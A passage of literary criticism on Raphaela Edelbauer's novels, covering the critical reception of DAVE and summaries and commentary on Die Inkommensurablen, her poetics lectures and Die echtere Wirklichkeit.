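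The first reactions were mostly enthusiastic. On 24 January 2021 the critic Denis Scheck called the book "a brainwave of a novel" on the television programme *Druckfrisch*. The same day, Daniel Grabner of the Austrian radio station FM4 wrote that it worked equally well as an exciting tech novel, a critique of faith in progress and a contribution to the debate about machine consciousness. New Books in German, which promotes German-language books to foreign publishers, quotes both critics. Carsten Otte, writing in *Die Zeit*, found the form as clever as the content and mentioned the abrupt cuts, propaganda material and collages of theory. In November, Wolfgang Paterno of the magazine *Profil* compared the novel's effect to a landslide. The bookseller Schweitzer Online reprints the passage on its page for *DAVE*.

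*Künstliche Intelligenz*, a favourable review from the Humanistische Union, a German civil-rights organisation, relates the laboratory to the present-day power of companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon and to the growing electricity consumption of server farms. The overheating in the first chapter fits the comparison with server farms well. The comparison with the companies is more of a stretch, because a sealed world with a single project has no market to dominate.

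Barbara Kadletz, in Buchkultur, predicted that the novel would please both literary purists and nerds. But she thought some of its cleverness went too far and might even be a little vain, and that the plot took one or two turns too many. She advised readers who know little about the history of programming to keep a device with internet access nearby.

Orthofer was cooler, giving the novel a B and calling it a solid, engaging read. He particularly liked the question of what Dave is for, but he judged the treatment of AI to be largely at a layman's level, found the final revelation hardly surprising and thought the book broke no new ground for the genre. He also complained that Syz's confusions and memory gaps give Edelbauer "arguably too free a hand". This last criticism is the strongest. The plot explains the gaps as the result of a mind that keeps restarting, but this explanation is too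 easy, because any contradiction in the book could then be deliberate, and readers can't tell a planted inconsistency from a mistake.

### Edelbauer's own position

The opinions about Dave so far belong to characters or critics. Syz looks forward to something like a god, but better because it really exists. Khatun says that she doubts even natural intelligence. In the plot, she is another program in Witteg's simulation, and the machine produces her doubts as much as it produces Syz's faith. That is a reason not to take her for Edelbauer's spokeswoman, even though she asks the best questions.

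The most quotable summary of the book's message also comes from someone other than Edelbauer. It appears in an unsigned notice from ZKM, the Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe, for a reading scheduled for 11 July 2021 that was cancelled. *Raphaela Edelbauer reads »DAVE«* (2021) describes *DAVE* as a book about a fallacy, the view that progress in the form of an intelligent machine can eliminate every human problem. That description fits Fröhlich's speeches, but the plot doesn't refute him, because Dave restarts before solving anything and the laboratory never learns whether its machine would have worked.

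Kadletz's portrait in Buchkultur appeared in February 2021, when the novel was new, and contains no statement by Edelbauer about AI. Baumgart and Brandstetter interpret the text of the novel and do not draw on interviews with her. These sources do not show what she thinks about the risks of AI, its regulation or the possibility of a conscious machine, though she may have discussed those subjects elsewhere.

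## What has she written since the Austrian Book Prize?

After *DAVE*, which is set in an unspecified future, Edelbauer wrote a historical novel, *Die Inkommensurablen* ("The Incommensurables", January 2023). It begins in Vienna at 6:32 a.m. on 30 July 1914, two days after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, when the other great powers are about to join. She has since published her lectures on poetics as *Routinen des Vergessens* ("Routines of Forgetting", 2024). Her novel *Die echtere Wirklichkeit* (roughly "The More Genuine Reality", 2025) is about five people who plan to take hostages on behalf of the concept of truth.

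### *Die Inkommensurablen*

Hans Ranftler, a seventeen-year-old farmhand who looks after horses in Tyrol, has come to Vienna to consult Helene Cheresch, a psychoanalyst with an interest in mass hysteria. He suffers from a "thought echo", in which people around him say aloud what he has just thought. Helene gives him a few minutes and tells him to return the next day. On his way out he meets Klara Nemec, who comes from one of the city's slums and is about to defend a doctoral thesis in mathematics. She introduces him to Adam, a young count and musician who has other people's memories.

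The three of them stay up all night, and New Books in German's *The Incommensurables* describes where they go. Adam's rehearsal of Arnold Schönberg's second string quartet ends in a brawl, much as the quartet's 1908 premiere in Vienna ended in uproar. Hans wears Adam's clothes to a formal dinner at Adam's parents' house, then goes to an underground bar called the Trabant, where he takes drugs. He learns that Adam has an illegitimate child and goes with Klara to her parents' hovel to fetch some papers. At the university, a mob breaks up Klara's examination and ends her hopes of a doctorate. Adam leaves for his regiment. Hans never meant to enlist, but a young man he met on arrival spots him and talks him into it.

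Klara's thesis is about incommensurable numbers. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. The side and the diagonal of a square are not. If the side is 1, the diagonal is √2. Suppose √2 were a fraction p/q in lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so p is even and can be written as 2r. Then q² = 2r², so q is even as well, and the fraction could have been reduced further, which is a contradiction. So √2 is not a fraction, and no ruler, however fine its divisions, can measure both lengths exactly.

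In German, the title can also refer to people, and it suits a count, a groom and a woman from the slums, who have no common measure in the society of 1914. Baumgart adds that an irrational number isn't anywhere in space, yet many people can think of the same one. Klara believes that "smouldering ideas" exist in the same way, and that the idea everybody shares in July 1914 is war.

She knows about sharing from experience, because she belongs to a "cluster" of people who all dream of the same village, the *Weiler* ("hamlet"). Most of them know only their own version of it and a small part of its territory. They all see a chandelier that they want but can't reach. Only Klara can leave her allotted place, which Baumgart sees as a reflection of her climb out of poverty. Edelbauer describes the village in the present tense and tells the rest of the story in the past. The village is Bohemian but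 has the strictness of a Silesian one, the steep streets of Tyrol and the magic of the Lower Austrian woods, so it resembles several parts of the empire without matching any particular place. "Bohemian villages" is also a German idiom for things one doesn't understand at all.

The dream turns out to have a disappointingly natural explanation. Helene planted it in her patients during their sessions, and the village in it is the one she comes from. When Hans sees the real village, he is shocked to realise that he has no way to tell dreams from reality. Baumgart connects this with the crowd psychology of the period. In the novel, Edelbauer refers to Gabriel Tarde, who in 1890 explained social change by imitation. Five years later, Gustave Le Bon argued that a psychological crowd needs a shared emotion more than a shared location, and that its members become more suggestible as their intelligence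 sinks. The dreamers are a crowd in Le Bon's sense even when they are asleep in their own homes.

The village is a flawed model of war fever, though, because one person put it into people's heads, one at a time, on a couch. Nobody did that to the crowds on the Ringstrasse, and Tarde's point was that people copy one another. Helene can't have caused Hans's thought echo either, since he had it before he met her. Hans takes the echo for a gift, but it may only mean that his thoughts are ordinary. Everyone in Vienna that week is saying the same few things about Serbia and honour, so anybody who thinks them will soon hear them from somebody else.

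Baumgart calls the village the lowest common denominator of the spirit of the age. The phrase is odd given the book's title, because incommensurable quantities have no common denominator. Perhaps that is why the unity in the novel always turns out to be false. Helene invented the shared village, and the shared cause, on its first day, destroys Klara's career.

In the last lines, Hans wishes that the Radetzky March had words so that he could sing along. The march, by Johann Strauss the Elder, is instrumental, so he wants to join in even though there is nothing to sing. Historians now doubt that the enthusiasm of 1914 was as widespread as people later remembered. They find it mainly among students and the urban middle class, and much less in the countryside, where people worried about the harvest. Hans, a groom from Tyrol, is therefore an unlikely convert, which makes the ending more convincing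 as a portrayal of someone who catches the city's mood in under two days.

The novel was longlisted for the German Book Prize in 2023 but not shortlisted. Tonio Schachinger, who had studied Sprachkunst at the same Viennese university as Edelbauer, won the prize for *Echtzeitalter*.

The reviewer for New Books in German praised Edelbauer's blend of fact and fiction and her treatment of women's rights and social injustice. Goethe-Institut's *Sitting on the powder keg* is just as warm, though it moves the action to August. Its reviewer compares the structure to *Dream Story*, Arthur Schnitzler's novella about a doctor wandering through Vienna at night, and particularly likes the glimpses of queer nightlife, which novels about Habsburg Vienna usually leave out. BookBeat's *De onmeetbaren* advertises the Dutch translation with a line from *Die Zeit* admiring a fine brush and a broad gesture. This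 praise is not a fair sample of critical opinion, because New Books in German and the Goethe-Institut exist partly to promote German-language culture abroad, and publishers choose the lines on their covers. An obvious complaint is that the novel fits too much into one night, including Schönberg, a soirée, a séance, a secret child and the foundations of mathematics, and that the three friends sometimes seem to be there to show the reader around.

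The artist collective sputnic adapted *Die Inkommensurablen* as a mixture of theatre, film and graphic novel at the Volkstheater in Vienna, with performances on 15 and 21 December 2023. The European Theatre Convention compares the novel to a road movie. The Burgtheater, Austria's national theatre, also had Edelbauer's first novel, *Das flüssige Land*, adapted, with Sara Ostertag directing and music by Paul Plut. New Books in German lists an Arabic and an Italian publisher for both *Das flüssige Land* and *DAVE*, and a French one for *Das flüssige Land*. Scholars outside the German-speaking countries have also taken an interest in her work. Shastina and Kazakova (2024), who work in the Russian town of Elabuga, published an article on her first three novels.

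### What she teaches about writing

From 13 to 15 June 2024, Edelbauer was the sixteenth Heinrich Heine guest lecturer at Leuphana University Lüneburg. The university gives the post to one established author a year. Earlier holders include Jenny Erpenbeck, Juli Zeh and Saša Stanišić, who beat her to the German Book Prize in 2019. According to the university's *Raphaela Edelbauer comes to Leuphana as Heinrich Heine guest lecturer* (2024), the programme consisted of a public evening with the radio presenter Andrea Gerk, about Edelbauer's poetics and *Die Inkommensurablen*, and a two-day workshop with students who had spent the semester on her books. The notice was published nine days before the event, so it does not include what she said.

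Edelbauer sets out her views on writing in her Wiesbaden lectures, *Routinen des Vergessens*. The first is about fiction, the second about the practice of writing and the third about metaphor. In the introduction, she returns to the thesis of *Entdecker*, that language is the basic building block of the universe, and adds that she means it literally. She therefore does not share the charitable reading, that the thesis is true only inside a book. She admits that such a radical position needs a fuller defence.

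Part of that defence comes from mathematics. In the fourth century, Pappus of Alexandria posed the problem of finding a point whose distances from several given lines stand in a given ratio. He pretended that he had already found it, gave the unknown a sign and calculated with that. Schoolchildren now do the same with x. For Edelbauer, this is a fiction that helps bring about its own discovery, and she also calls reality "a very special and privileged form of fiction". That doesn't follow, because the value of x in x + 3 = 5 is settled before anyone works it out, and writing 7 doesn't change it.

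She is more persuasive about novels. If somebody says that Wiesbaden has 283 million inhabitants, one can check with the city administration, while rereading the sentence would not help. But a novelist who writes that it was a cold November in Wiesbaden and had rained for five days creates both a world and a fact in it, so there is nothing outside the sentence to compare it with. This works as long as the narrator is honest. A novel can also contain false sentences, which readers notice when they don't fit the others.

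Edelbauer also borrows a distinction from the video-game designer Shigeru Miyamoto, who said that Nintendo cares about reality in its games, not realism. Realism is imitation, and the closer a game comes to a photograph, the more eerie its small mistakes look. Reality means that a world is complete and obeys its own laws, which is why the cartoon landscapes of *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild* feel solid to her. This describes well what she attempted with Groß-Einland, the sinking town in *Das flüssige Land*.

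But Edelbauer takes the idea further than Miyamoto needed to. She regards philosophy and literature as one field and says that the test of truth in both is the inner coherence of the text. The standard objection is that a good conspiracy theory is also coherent, and often leaves less unexplained than the facts do. Many characters in her next novel are furious about this problem.

### *Die echtere Wirklichkeit*

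The first chapter is numbered ω, the last letter of the Greek alphabet, and Edelbauer opens it with a manifesto. According to the first article, there is only one truth, which is absolute and neither a social construction nor one perspective among many. The manifesto belongs to Aletheia, a cell of five people in a Viennese house that squatters have occupied since 1962. The chapter is set on the night before their attack. At dawn, they intend to blow up a statue outside parliament. They then plan to take 200 people hostage at a congress in the university, make them kneel, and wait for the broadcaster ORF to arrive so that their leader can read the manifesto on television. They know that they have no political demands, only theoretical ones.

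The narrator, Petra, calls herself Byproxy. She is 21 and, according to DAI Heidelberg, joined the group after leaving assisted living. She has used a wheelchair since a car accident in Sweden. Her companions are Bernward, who is still rewriting the manifesto at midnight; Brigitte, who thinks philosophy means action; a bomb-maker known as the Surgeon; and the gentle Paul, who got out of prison three months ago. They quarrel about suicide capsules, and the Surgeon asks whether they couldn't simply shoot one of the philosophy professors.

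The farce draws on a real dispute about truth. Edelbauer took her first epigraph from a debate between the philosophers Pascal Engel and Richard Rorty. Engel recalls hearing Michel Foucault teach in the 1970s that truth is only an instrument of power, and then seeing him march behind a banner that read "Truth and Justice". Rorty thought philosophers could drop the idea of truth as agreement with reality and talk about justification instead. Bernward quotes a definition of Rorty's "ironist", somebody who believes that no vocabulary for justifying one's convictions is final, and attacks it by asking how such a person can reject alternative facts with a good conscience.

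The manifesto's best argument, in its third article, is that sceptics confuse truth with the perception of truth. People's views of the world differ and change, but it doesn't follow that the world differs with them. A reader can accept this and still reject the fourth article's claim that postmodern philosophy is to blame for populism, conspiracy theories and attacks on science. Conspiracy theorists usually claim to know exactly what happened, and rarely say that everything is relative. No theory of truth implies the manifesto's conclusion that only "philosophical force of arms" can end the crisis. If a statement is true regardless of what anyone thinks, making hostages kneel has no effect on its truth.

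Aletheia also begins its campaign with a lie. Byproxy is to sit near the explosion, pose as a victim and draw the police and doctors away. Paul suggests stage blood, but she insists on cutting herself because they need "absolute authenticity". The name is awkward for a group that relies on deception. *Aletheia* is Greek for truth, but Martin Heidegger, whose book Bernward is holding when the scene begins, understood the word as "unconcealment" and denied that truth is fundamentally a matter of statements matching facts.

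Bernward then says that the job of language is to create rather than describe, and Paul tells him this is a little too poetic for the manifesto. Edelbauer has given Bernward a view very close to her own favourite idea, though he is about to take 200 hostages for the opposite one and doesn't notice the contradiction.

Byproxy is the one who acts on it. She says a decoy has to be good at taking on other people's identities and quickly dropping them. She drafts a sad life story that would win over a court: an orphan, years in hospitals, a best friend who burned to death in the accident. She is pleased with how it sounds. The chapter ends with what each of the five wants, and Byproxy wants to tell stories.

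In *Die Welt* on 27 August 2025, Richard Kämmerlings praised a "brilliant plot twist" in Edelbauer's novel that leads readers onto the thin ice of the post-factual. The twist isn't revealed in the passage of his review reprinted on a bookseller's page. It probably involves Byproxy's past, which, according to DAI Heidelberg's summary, begins to falter along with the group's claim to truth as the attack approaches. Kämmerlings concludes that storytelling has always been post-truth and calls the result a victory for fiction. This conclusion is neat but too quick, because people who buy a novel have agreed to be told things that never happened, unlike voters listening to a minister or Byproxy's companions.

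In Buchkultur's *Sonderheft Österreich* (2025), Andreas Knabl called the character an ice-cold manipulator who quickly rises to lead the group, and compared her to the vicious women in Elfriede Jelinek's work. He described the book as a political thriller, a satire on scholars and a very funny declaration of love to Vienna, and hoped it would win many prizes. Christina Janousek, in a review listed by Buchszene, read it as a scathing attack on the Austrian media.

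### Ideas as places

Baumgart published her comparison of the first three novels in 2024, before this novel existed. She argues that each of them turns something private or abstract into a landscape that characters can enter. In *Das flüssige Land* it is a town's guilt, in *Die Inkommensurablen* it is a public mood, and in *DAVE* it is a single mind, with the building as its memory palace. She borrows the term "chronotope" from the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who used it for the way time and space fuse in a work of literature, so that a place makes time visible and takes its meaning from it. The prisoners buried under Groß-Einland are the clearest example, because the past is literally in the ground. Baumgart acknowledges that *DAVE* fits less neatly, since only several versions of one person share its landscape.

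The squat in *Die echtere Wirklichkeit* is a realistic place, with mould, a broken heating system and an address at the corner of Vorgartenstrasse and Hillerstrasse. To that extent, the pattern of fantastic settings stops with the third novel. But Edelbauer still gives ideas a physical form. Cardboard covers the broken windows, so five people who believe in a reality beyond all opinion can't see out of their own house. At least thirty stacks of books cover the floor, some of them chest-high, and Byproxy can't get her wheelchair past them to the toilet. Paul has to crawl over Bernward's mattress to clear away what she calls the barriers of theory. Later, on the way to her room, she knocks over books by Baudrillard, Adorno and Rorty herself.
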